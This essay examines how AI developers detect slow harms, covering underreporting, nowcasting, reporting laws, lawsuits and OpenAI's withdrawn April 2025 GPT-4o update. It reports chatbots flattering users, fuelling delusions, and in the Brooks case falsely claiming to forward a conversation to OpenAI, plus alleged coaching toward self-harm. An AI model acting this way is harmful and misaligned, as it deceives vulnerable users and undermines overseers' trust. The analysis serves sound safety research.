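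Chatbot users have no medical training, no prescription record and often no idea where to report harm. They probably report no larger a share of harms than doctors do, except for harms as conspicuous as a shooting. Nobody has measured that share for chatbots in general. Drug companies can estimate it for their products using the method in *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, 2022). For two eye medicines, the paper compares voluntary reports per 10,000 daily doses sold with the reactions per 10,000 doses in a study that actively looked for them.

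### Reports that are still on their way

Some missing reports are only late. If a developer knows how long reports usually take, it can estimate how many are still to come, a method that epidemiologists call *nowcasting*:

expected total = reports so far ÷ share that has usually arrived by now

Suppose 40% of the reports about a quarter's harms usually arrive before the quarter ends. If 30 have arrived by then, the developer should expect 30 ÷ 0.4 = 75 in total, with 45 still to come. The table applies the same calculation to a whole year.

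| Quarter in which the harm happened | Share of reports usually in by the end of December | Reports so far | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | 100% | 75 | 75 |
| April to June | 92% | 69 | 75 |
| July to September | 72% | 54 | 75 |
| October to December | 40% | 30 | 75 |

Harm has not changed, but without the correction the developer would think it had fallen by 60% during the year and might credit its latest model.

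The estimate of 75 is uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 51 to 107, because chance alone could easily turn an expected 30 reports into 22 or 38. The uncertainty grows as the share of reports that arrives in time gets smaller. If that share is usually only 1%, a single report raises the estimated total from zero to 100.

The correction also fails if people start reporting at a different speed. Suppose a newspaper story in November prompts users to report right away, so that 60% of the fourth quarter's reports arrive by December instead of 40%. The 30 reports then imply a total of 50, but the developer, still assuming 40%, estimates 75, which is 50% too high.

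A developer also can't assume that the reporting delay for one kind of harm applies to another. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in the AI Incident Database, reports of self-driving car incidents arrived a mean of 170 days after the event. For deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video, the median delay since 2021 was one day. A mean and a median aren't directly comparable, since a few very late reports can raise a mean a lot, but a correction suited to self-driving car incidents would still be wrong for deepfakes.

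The main limitation of nowcasting is that it estimates only how many reports will arrive, and most harms are never reported. If people reported 6% of harms, as in the typical drug study, the 75 reports would represent 1,250 harms. Nowcasting also doesn't account for harms that have not yet happened.

### When rising counts exaggerate the danger

The number of reports in a year is roughly a product of three things:

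reports = amount of use × harm per use × share of harms reported

If use doubles and press attention triples the share of incidents that people report, reports rise sixfold even though the product is as safe as before. *Exposure* is the amount of use that could have led to harm, such as miles driven or conversations held. Without a measure of exposure, a count of reports can make AI look more and more dangerous simply because more people use it.

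Even after dividing by exposure, a rise in reports could mean that a larger share of harms is being reported. *Why are there deadly drugs?* notes that reports to the US Food and Drug Administration of serious drug reactions grew 2.6-fold between 1998 and 2005, four times faster than outpatient prescriptions. More prescriptions therefore can't explain most of the growth, which, like the rise in recorded assaults at US colleges, could reflect more harm or more reporting.

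Press attention can distort the number of reported incidents in both directions. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI systems, argues that public interest in AI brings in more incident reports just as use is growing, which makes the two look more closely connected than they are. But as AI becomes routine, journalists may stop covering incidents that would once have been news. The paper suggests that under-reporting is probably by far the larger effect, but it doesn't measure either. Companies' own figures have a different bias, because a company that spends more on detecting misuse will find more of it.

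A vivid phrase can also lead people to mistake a collection of press stories for a measurement. Abraham and colleagues recount that the AI Incident Database published a blog post describing deepfake fraud as "a default business model". Four days later, the Guardian reported in a headline that a study had found such fraud on an industrial scale.

### Two attempts to separate use from danger

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, estimate harm and exposure separately and compare how fast each is growing. Their main example concerns Americans who talk to chatbots about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They count a conversation as harm if the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them.

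| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the OECD's monitor | 8 | 77 | Almost 10 times |
| Separate individual cases among those entries | 1 | 3 | 3 times |
| Estimated conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
| Estimated conversations in which the chatbot responded badly | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Share of conversations with a bad response | 60% | 33% | Down by almost half |

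Most of the entries in the first row were duplicates, reports of lawsuits or general articles about the problem, so that row alone would give the false impression that chatbots had become far more dangerous. In the last row, a smaller share of responses were bad, although their total number still rose by 1.6 million. A parent choosing a chatbot needs the share, while a health service planning for its patients needs the total.

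The estimates depend heavily on figures from OpenAI, which had published the share of ChatGPT users whose conversations in a given week showed signs of suicidal planning (0.15%) and how well its successive models responded. Mengesha and colleagues applied both sets of figures to all chatbots in both years. The estimated exposure therefore tripled with the number of users, and any error in OpenAI's grading of its own models carries over into the last two rows. After allowing for rough margins of error, they put the probability that use was rising while harm per use was falling at only 59%, with 10% for both rising and the rest for no clear answer.

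The harm in this example is a bad response, which is visible at once. Dividing by the same year's use would understate a slow harm, the same error that makes a growing epidemic look milder than it is. If the harm took a year to appear and use tripled each year, as it did here, the chatbot would look three times safer than it is.

Abraham and colleagues compared the AI Incident Database with California's official collision records for self-driving cars. Companies that test these cars in the state must report collisions within ten days. Between January 2019 and February 2025, the database recorded at most four self-driving incidents in a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.12, where 1 would mean they rose and fell together and 0 that they were unrelated. Allowing for a two-month reporting delay raised it only to 0.20.

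The comparison is somewhat unfair because the database also covers crashes outside California and rarely includes minor ones like scraped bumpers. But even though car crashes are sudden, easy to attribute and often newsworthy, the press-based count gave almost no indication of whether collisions were rising or falling.

The state's mileage records also show why incident counts should be compared with miles driven. From December 2020 to November 2024, the number of incidents in the database stayed roughly flat while the cars drove many more miles, so incidents per million miles appeared to decline. Abraham and colleagues conclude that the number of incidents reflects growing use rather than growing risk. Their data offer some support for this, but the decline was not statistically significant (P = 0.27).

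Nobody records deepfake use the way miles driven are recorded, so the researchers counted how many programmers had bookmarked eight popular deepfake tools. They used Google searches for "deepfake" to adjust for public attention. The adjusted level of risk rose in March 2022, about a year before the raw number of incidents surged. But people may search for deepfakes because deepfakes are doing more harm, in which case the adjustment removes part of the real increase. The researchers concluded that statistical models were not enough, and that panels of experts should make the final judgment with the models' help.

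### What the law requires companies to report

Reporting laws can raise r by making companies pass on what they know. The main examples are the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act.

| Rule | Whom it covers | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 72 | Providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants | Collecting and analysing data on how the system performs after release |
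| AI Act, Article 73 | The same | Reporting serious incidents within 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days otherwise |
| EU code of practice, Measure 3.5 | Signatories whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk" | Monitoring the models after release |
| SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful models | Reporting critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |

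Under the Act's original timetable, Articles 72 and 73 were to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for high-risk systems, in some cases until 2028, so when a provider's duties begin depends on the final timetable for its type of system. Most general chatbots are not high-risk systems under the Act, but the models behind the largest ones come under Article 55, which has applied since August 2025 and also requires providers to report serious incidents. The code of practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act's rules for such models. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

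A "serious incident" under the AI Act is one that directly or indirectly leads to any of these results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The definition sets no limit on how long the harm may take, so some slow harms qualify. A suicide after a year of conversations could count, and so could a hiring tool that has illegally put women at a slight disadvantage for years. But if a chatbot makes ten million people slightly lonelier, none of them has suffered serious harm to their health. The cancelled insurance is a doubtful case, because the burst pipe destroyed the woman's property and the chatbot only left her without compensation.

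The reporting deadlines don't help anyone discover slow harms sooner, since they start when the provider learns of an incident. Article 72 and Measure 3.5 seem more promising, because a company could use its monitoring to look for gradual effects. However, Mengesha and colleagues note that neither specifies how to analyse the data, and that incident reports under the Act go to different authorities, which have no duty to combine or publish them.

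*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, June 2025) recommended a system for reporting the harms that AI causes in practice. California's SB 53 covers much less. According to Sidhu and colleagues, its critical safety incidents are deaths or injuries from stolen model weights or from loss of control over a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. If a chatbot contributed to a thousand suicides, each in a separate conversation, probably none would count as a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act, which applies from 2027, uses the same definition of catastrophic risk.

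### Lawsuits as late signals

A lawsuit can put a harm on record when no reporting law applies. Filing dates also make it possible to measure how long some alleged harms took to reach a court. The dates in the table come from the law firm Faegre Drinker, Asianet Newsable and a complaint by the Florida Attorney General (2026). In each case, the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT contributed to the deaths.

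| Event | When it happened | Lawsuit | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide of Adam Raine, aged 16 | April 2025 | August 2025 | 4 to 5 months |
| Shooting at Florida State University | April 2025 | May 2026 | About 13 months |
| Death of Sam Nelson, a Texas teenager, after taking drugs | 2025 | May 2026 | 4 to 16 months |

These delays run from the harm to the report, so they exclude any time between the chat and the harm. According to the Florida complaint, the university gunman asked ChatGPT how to operate his gun minutes before he began shooting. The typical delay is probably longer than the table shows, because the table can't yet include a family that lost someone in 2025 and sues in 2028. All three cases also involve deaths, which have a definite date and give relatives a strong reason to search through old chats.

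Governments took longer to act. In December 2025, attorneys general from several states wrote to OpenAI and other companies to demand better safeguards, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Continues Fight to Protect Children* (2025). Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI on 1 June 2026, three and a half years after ChatGPT's release. That same month, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) reported a joint investigation by state attorneys general. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued on 14 October, and Texas has also sued, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

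The eight states allege that OpenAI broke consumer protection laws by harming children and deceiving adults. Levy (2026) reports in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that Iowa accuses ChatGPT of giving dangerous medical advice, encouraging paranoia and coaching people to hurt others or kill themselves. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from telling their parents what they have told it. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

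OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and reminders to take a break, and that no system can be perfect, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). It said it wants to work with states on industry-wide rules. The company also said that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and that nearly nine in ten teenage users use it for learning, information or similar purposes. This average can't rule out serious harm to a small number of heavy users. In the Florida State University case, OpenAI denies responsibility and says ChatGPT gave only factual answers available from public sources and did not encourage illegal activity.

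The number of lawsuits is a poor measure of the number of harms. The Guardian (2026) reported that in September 2026 lawyers filed 30 new suits on behalf of victims of a single mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, alleging that ChatGPT had induced the attack. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) points out that the eight state complaints share the same lawyers and contain long identical passages. They are therefore closer to one accusation than to eight independent ones. Publicity about one lawsuit can also prompt others over events that had already happened. Fortune (2025) reported that ten weeks after Adam Raine's parents sued, seven more lawsuits alleged that ChatGPT had driven people to suicide or harmful delusions. The first suit may have helped other families recognise what had happened to them, or encouraged them to blame ChatGPT for something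 it didn't cause.

The Florida complaint does allege slow harms, claiming that users have lost critical thinking skills and that children have become addicted. It names victims and dates for deaths but relies largely on research for loneliness and dependence. For example, it presents the four-week trial by Fang and colleagues as evidence of harm, although that trial couldn't show whether heavy use caused loneliness or resulted from it.

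## Do developers' beliefs in fact become too optimistic?

Ratings, usage statistics and incident reports leave out slow harms, but the people who read them may know that and allow for it. To find out whether developers' beliefs become too optimistic, a researcher would need estimates that developers wrote down at the time. Suppose that before a launch, a developer predicts that its model will seriously harm 20 in every 10,000 users within two years. After six months without bad news it lowers the figure to 10, and after a year to 5. If the true figure is 40, the developer was too optimistic at the start and became more so, but if it is 5, the same revisions made its estimate correct.

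No published study appears to have tracked AI developers' beliefs about slow harms in this way. *The Perils of Agency* (2026) reports interviews with IBM developers about the risks of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The interviewers asked the developers to recall recent discussions of a risk, but people may remember a discussion differently once they know what happened next.

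The closest thing to a measurement over time comes from model cards, the descriptions that developers publish alongside their models. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compared cards from 2022 and 2024 on Hugging Face, a website where anyone can share a model. The share of cards with a section on risks fell from 17% to 14%, and in 2024 more than four in five of those sections contained only the website's blank template. Of the risks that developers mentioned, 0.6% concerned people relying too much on AI or losing control over their own decisions, compared with 7% in a collection drawn from research on AI risk and 2% of the cases in the AI Incident Database. The share of such risks among the distinct risks on the cards had not changed significantly since 2022.

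This looks more like a lack of interest in slow harms from the start than a growing confidence that they won't happen. But how often a risk appears on model cards doesn't show how likely developers think it is, especially as 96% of the risk sections were exact copies of others. Few of these developers run anything like ChatGPT. The incident database doesn't show the correct share either, because it relies mostly on press reports.

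The remaining evidence is companies' statements and decisions. A company facing lawsuits will choose its public statements carefully, so internal records would be better evidence. In June 2026, 42 state attorneys general demanded OpenAI's records on sycophancy and user retention, among other subjects, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026).

Launch decisions are also hard to interpret, because they depend on what a company stands to gain as well as on what it believes. Suppose an on-time release is worth $10 million to a company and a scandal would cost it $100 million. If the company cares only about money, it will release the model when it puts the chance of a scandal below 10%. If a new rival raises the value of an on-time release to $30 million, that limit rises to 30%. The company could then raise its estimate of the danger from 5% to 20% and still release its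 next model. An outsider who saw only the two releases could not tell that the company had become more worried.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI released and withdrew in April 2025 has the fullest public record of any launch. OpenAI published an account a week later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), published in The New York Times, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of whom spoke anonymously.

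The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own, including better use of memory and fresher data. OpenAI also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs ratings. The company believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Engineers made many versions of the update and narrowed them down to a handful with high scores for intelligence and safety. OpenAI then ran A/B tests, in which users preferred the answers of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI's automated tests of the model's behaviour also generally looked good.

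OpenAI has people try each new model by hand, which it calls a "vibe check". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt off because it praised users extravagantly and was too eager to keep them talking. Three employees said the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI acknowledges earlier discussions about sycophancy in GPT-4o, but says that nobody explicitly flagged it during the hands-on testing of this update and that some testers felt the behaviour was "slightly off". A specific complaint about sycophancy would have been a much clearer warning than a vague sense that something was wrong.

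OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favourable numbers. It launched the model because the users who had tried it liked it, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained right away that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

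That previous version, GG, dated from late March. OpenAI described its behaviour as "more balanced", but its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. The company kept GG to preserve its improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

### What appeared in days and what took months

A short feedback horizon can't explain why OpenAI released HH. Flattery is visible in the first reply, and the company's testers had noticed something wrong before the launch. The A/B tests failed because they measured whether people liked the answers, and many people like flattery. A direct test for sycophancy would have found the flattery in an afternoon. A longer A/B test might have helped if users had tired of the praise, as people in the trial by Kirk and colleagues tired of warm chatbots.

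Delusions and dependence took longer to come to light.

| Problem | First known warning inside OpenAI | When OpenAI said GPT-4o had fallen short | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery in the April update | Testers, shortly before release | Late April 2025 | Days or weeks |
| Delusions | Emails from users, March 2025 | 4 August 2025 | Four to five months |
| Emotional dependence | Concerns about another company's app, 2020 | 4 August 2025 | About five years |

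In March 2025, Altman and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries later found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died.

Such a crisis can take weeks to develop. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) analysed more than a million words of conversation in which ChatGPT spent nearly a month persuading a man named Allan Brooks that the fate of the world was in his hands. When Brooks realised what had happened and tried to report it, ChatGPT falsely told him that it was passing the conversation on to OpenAI for review.

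Latency therefore explains only part of the delay before August. During those months, OpenAI's investigators were searching chats for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for self-harm or distress. In the coverage formula, this means r was low even for harms that had already appeared, so those harms could seem slower to develop than they were.

In October, OpenAI published its first estimates of how common these problems were. In a given week, 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, so 0.07% is 560,000 people. The share affected over a year could range from 0.07%, if the same people show these signs every week, to 3.6%, if they are different people each week. The figures don't show how many of these people were ill before they used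 ChatGPT. They also come from conversations after the release of GPT-5 in August, so they can't show how many people GPT-4o had affected in the spring.

### Did OpenAI lack the information or discount it?

The A/B tests gave OpenAI almost no information about severe harm. OpenAI had about 500 million weekly users that spring, so 50 known crises amount to one in 10 million. Even if the true number was a thousand times higher, a test with 10,000 users would have included one case on average, and only if it had run for long enough. OpenAI's launch process included neither a sycophancy test nor its research on emotional reliance. OpenAI wrote in May that people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, so experience with older versions was a poor guide.

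However, people inside and outside OpenAI had described these dangers for years. In 2020, its staff debated whether to let the companion app Replika use OpenAI's technology. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research, tested OpenAI's model with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and sometimes got disturbing, detailed guidance. She told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". A researcher described the risk of sycophantic models in 2021, and Anthropic built a test for sycophancy in 2022. A month-long trial that OpenAI ran with MIT in late 2024 found that the heaviest users fared worst, although it couldn't show why.

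The second reading fits the April launch better. OpenAI had the testers' warning and has admitted giving more weight to the A/B results. It is harder to judge whether that was unreasonable at the time. The testers' unease about HH was weak evidence if they had also felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out fine, but OpenAI hasn't published a record of their earlier reactions and how those updates turned out.

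For delusions and dependence, both readings are partly right. OpenAI knew that such harm was possible but not how common it was, mainly because it had not looked. Adler found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. This suggests that the company could have detected conversations like his if it had searched for them, though it doesn't show that anyone at OpenAI saw such flags at the time.

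### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as sycophancy and deception as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It added sycophancy tests to its launch process and planned an early testing phase for volunteers. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, it also promised to weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily. Long-term satisfaction is a better target than a thumbs-up, though a person who depends on a chatbot, or is deluded by it, may be satisfied with it for a long time.

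In August, OpenAI began reminding users to take breaks during long sessions. It said it had worked with more than 90 physicians on ways to assess long conversations, and that it was setting up an advisory group on mental health and youth development. GPT-5, released the same month, flattered users less and challenged delusional ideas more. OpenAI later began searching chats for talk of suicide and self-harm, and introduced alerts for parents whose children say they plan to hurt themselves.

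Some of these measures have worked less well than intended. *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* (Pulitzer Center) describes a tiny team that can't keep up with the disturbing messages it is supposed to review. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report that the parental alerts failed.

Most of the changes concern what the model writes, which testers can check before a launch. With these changes, testers should catch another case like HH, but they would be less likely to detect a harm that builds up over a year of answers that each look harmless.

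### Why organisations might drift

Theories of how organisations learn give reasons to expect errors in both directions. Levinthal and March (1993), in *The Myopia of Learning*, argue that organisations make sense of confusing experience by dividing it up. Marketing and production departments, for example, each judge their own experiments and ignore their effects on each other. This helps them learn quickly, but it leads the organisation to overlook the long run, the wider system and its own failures. OpenAI divided its work in a similar way. The product team tracked return visits, another team judged tone and the investigators looked for crime, so all three could miss a user who was slowly losing touch with reality.

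Levinthal and March also explain why experience with rare disasters leads to overconfidence. If many safety teams each look after a reactor with a 1% chance of a serious accident every year, about 90% of them will have had no accident after ten years (0.99^10), and many will think their reactor is safer than it is. By contrast, most scientists looking for a major discovery never make one, so they underestimate their chances. Companies add to the overconfidence by promoting people whose projects succeeded, including those who were just lucky. These arguments are about organisations in general and don't show how large the effect is at any AI company.

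In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2015, first published in 1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how people get used to warning signs. In January 1986, engineers advised NASA not to launch the space shuttle Challenger below 53°F (12°C), because cold could affect the rubber seals in its booster rockets. Managers overruled them. The shuttle took off at 36°F (2°C) and broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven people on board.

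Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that Vaughan found a routine NASA had followed consistently, where she had expected to find managers who had knowingly broken the rules. Engineers had found problems with the seals after earlier flights, applied a fix and seen the next shuttle return safely. At each review they compared the latest damage with what NASA had accepted before, so the standard fell without anyone deciding to lower it. Vaughan called this the *normalisation of deviance* and described it as "an incremental descent into poor judgment" (quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*).

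OpenAI's return to GG partly resembles this. Compared with HH, a version that Altman considered too sycophantic could seem balanced. But normalisation requires a warning sign that people see repeatedly. NASA's engineers could inspect the seals after each flight, whereas a developer sees no damage from a cancelled insurance policy until the pipe bursts. Vaughan's theory therefore applies better to visible faults that a company learns to tolerate than to harms outside its data.

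The *hot stove effect* instead makes beliefs too pessimistic. It is named after the cat that burns itself on a hot stove and then avoids cold ones too. In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) show that anyone who repeats what worked and drops what failed will become biased against options that at first looked worse than they are.

Suppose 100 companies test the same chatbot feature, which is worth 2 points to the average user. In a one-month trial, half of them measure 5 points and half measure −1, by chance. These results average 2, the correct value. The companies that measured −1 drop the feature, so they never discover their mistake. The others keep it, gather more data and settle on 2. The 100 companies' average belief is then 0.5 points, which is too pessimistic. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the result to cases where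 people use a disappointing option less without giving it up.

This argument assumes that continued use will correct a belief that is too optimistic. Suppose the feature also does 4 points of harm a year later, after every company's data end, so that its true value is −2. The companies that kept it still believe it is worth 2, and more months of the same data won't correct them. Those that dropped it believe it is worth −1, which is much closer to the truth, but only by luck. For slow harms, the effect can leave some companies too pessimistic about features they abandoned and others too optimistic about features they kept.

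### Optimism, pessimism or neither

Some of OpenAI's statements went further than its data could support. In August 2025, OpenAI described GPT-4o's failures to recognise delusion or dependency as "rare", more than two months before it published any estimate. In mid-October, Altman said the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and that ChatGPT could therefore be more of a friend again. By then, GPT-5 had been available for less than three months, which was too short to show whether it causes less long-term dependence than GPT-4o.

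There was good evidence that GPT-5 had improved in what could be tested quickly, but the weaknesses that remained in two evaluations concerned slower harms. Psychiatrists at Stanford University, working with the non-profit Common Sense Media, found that it was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems and gave more specific advice, but missed harmful patterns over long conversations. Researchers at MIT found it much improved in simulated crises, but still weak at responding to people who felt addicted to chatbots.

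In November, about two weeks after publishing its estimates, OpenAI made ChatGPT warmer and more conversational. Axios' *The risks of giving ChatGPT more personality* (2025) warns that this could be dangerous for isolated or vulnerable people, but also quotes the argument that people often confuse warmth with sycophancy. The distinction is reasonable, and the trial by Kirk and colleagues found no clear effect of warmth on wellbeing over four weeks, although people became more attached to the warmer versions.

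Commercial pressure could explain the same decisions without any change in belief. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, he wrote that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. An executive whose view of the risks of warmth hadn't changed might still have approved it under that pressure.

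There is less sign of lasting pessimism after visible incidents. The best example is OpenAI, which stopped supplying the Replika app and in 2021 banned other developers from using its models for adult content. As the hot stove effect would predict, the ban cut off most of OpenAI's chances to learn whether such uses could be made safe. But nobody has shown that the ban was too cautious, and in late 2025 the company decided to relax it for adults.

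OpenAI did not avoid friendly chatbots for long after April 2025. That August, it restored GPT-4o when users protested, whereas in the usual account of the hot stove effect nobody argues for the abandoned option. Outsiders would also struggle to detect excessive pessimism, because companies rarely announce the products they cancelled after a bad trial. The public record consists mostly of launches, which may make developers look bolder than they are.

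The remaining possibility is that developers know their early data are incomplete and don't let good news reassure them. Some clearly know the data are incomplete. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that its tests "won't catch everything". A new, more humanlike voice mode had prompted it to run a trial with MIT. OpenAI had never studied users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT before, so one researcher described the work as "going into the darkness". Anthropic's survey of Claude users, its search for distorted beliefs in their conversations, and OpenAI's trial with students in Estonia are also attempts to find harms that ratings miss. Companies that were sure their products caused no harm that develops slowly would have little reason to pay for such research, except perhaps to reassure the public.

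Developers have also warned the public about AI, sometimes in stronger terms than their critics. In September 2026, OpenAI said the industry had not solved its problems well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*). This suggests that good data had not made the company complacent about AI in general. However, the warning followed alarming behaviour by models during tests and concerned the pace of future development. A company can worry about its next model while remaining complacent about how its current one affects people over several years.

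Staff had also foreseen a slow harm. Court documents unsealed the same month show that OpenAI and Microsoft employees privately warned that their products could replace journalism (Katz, 2026, *OpenAI’s Head of ChatGPT Warned Publishers Faced an ‘Existential Threat’*). The employees didn't need years of data to expect this, and the companies released the products anyway.

Of the three hypotheses, drift towards optimism has some support in OpenAI's 2025 statements about mental health, and lasting pessimism has very little. But early data don't seem to have falsely reassured the staff who built the safeguards, ran the MIT trial and objected to HH, so a single answer for the whole company may be misleading. The evidence also comes mainly from one company, which journalists and lawyers have examined unusually closely because things went wrong there.

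Disagreement inside a company affects which beliefs guide its decisions. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) reports that executives put release dates ahead of two employees' warnings about the security of internal tests. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, who wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that former colleagues had become afraid to speak up. The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three researchers also note that 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition on pacing AI development, so open concern was common at the company that summer.

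Levinthal and March point out that when dissatisfied people leave an organisation, they leave it to less demanding people. Suppose eight of a company's ten managers put the chance of serious slow harm at 1% and the other two put it at 20%. The average is 4.8%. If the two worried managers resign or stop speaking up, the average of the views still voiced falls to 1%, although nobody has changed their mind.

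## How can a developer learn about effects that appear after its data end?

When staff disagree about a slow harm, a developer can settle part of the disagreement by measuring it. The most direct way is to keep a *holdout group* of randomly chosen users on an old version, or without a feature, long after everyone else has changed, and compare them with the other users. The comparison is fair only if the same kinds of people drop out of both groups.

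### How Google measured a slow change in its users

Google wanted to know whether people who see many poor ads on its search page gradually learn to ignore ads. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, explain that running an ordinary A/B test for longer didn't answer the question. An extra ad changes the number of clicks immediately, and the size of that effect drifts with the season and with other updates to the search engine. This drift could easily hide the slow change in users' habits.

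They treated the two groups differently, usually for about three months, and then showed both the same ads. Any difference in how readily people then clicked had to come from what they had seen before. EDIC used the same reasoning when it compared diabetes patients after offering all of them intensive treatment.

This method gives no result until the treatment ends. The team also showed the test version each day to a new random sample of people who otherwise saw ordinary ads, so that it could track the change as it happened. The new sample and the long-term group saw the same thing that day, so a difference between them reflected the long-term group's earlier exposure.

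*Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports that the quality of the ads people had already seen or clicked changed their willingness to click on ads. This change was quick at first and then levelled off. Google cut the number of ads on its mobile search page by about half over two years, though a short test might have suggested that more ads would make more money.

A chatbot developer could copy the design to look for a loss of skill. It could give one group of users finished answers and another group hints for three months, then give both groups the same version and compare how much help they ask for. But a request for help is only a rough sign of lost skill, and the comparison would miss anyone who had stopped using the chatbot.

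### Do long tests change the answer?

Effects on the outcomes that online platforms usually track usually don't appear only after the data end. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Participants thought that effects rarely switch between positive and negative over time. In 95% of 200 tests at Netflix, the launch decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months.

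The exceptions often involve the quality of content. Facebook turned off some of its quality rules, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but up after three months.

A chatbot's flattery is more like clickbait than like most changes to a website, so AI developers may meet these exceptions more often than Netflix does. The reassuring evidence also has gaps. Platforms tend to stop clearly bad changes early, so those changes are seldom tested for long. And the tests mostly track use or revenue, which would not reveal a harm that doesn't reduce use.

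Long holdouts keep some users from improvements and cost money, because engineers have to maintain an old version. If the main product keeps changing, the holdout measures the combined effect of many updates and can't show which one caused the harm. It can still answer questions nobody had when it began. Facebook keeps some users out of its experiments to measure the experiments' cumulative effect, and *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* used that group for a nine-year study of how ads affect people.

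### Has an AI developer published a holdout?

No developer of a general chatbot appears to have published an experiment that lasted a year. Microsoft came closest with Copilot, the assistant built into its office programs. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) reports a six-month experiment in 66 large firms. Each firm could buy only a few licences at the time, and a lottery decided which workers got them.

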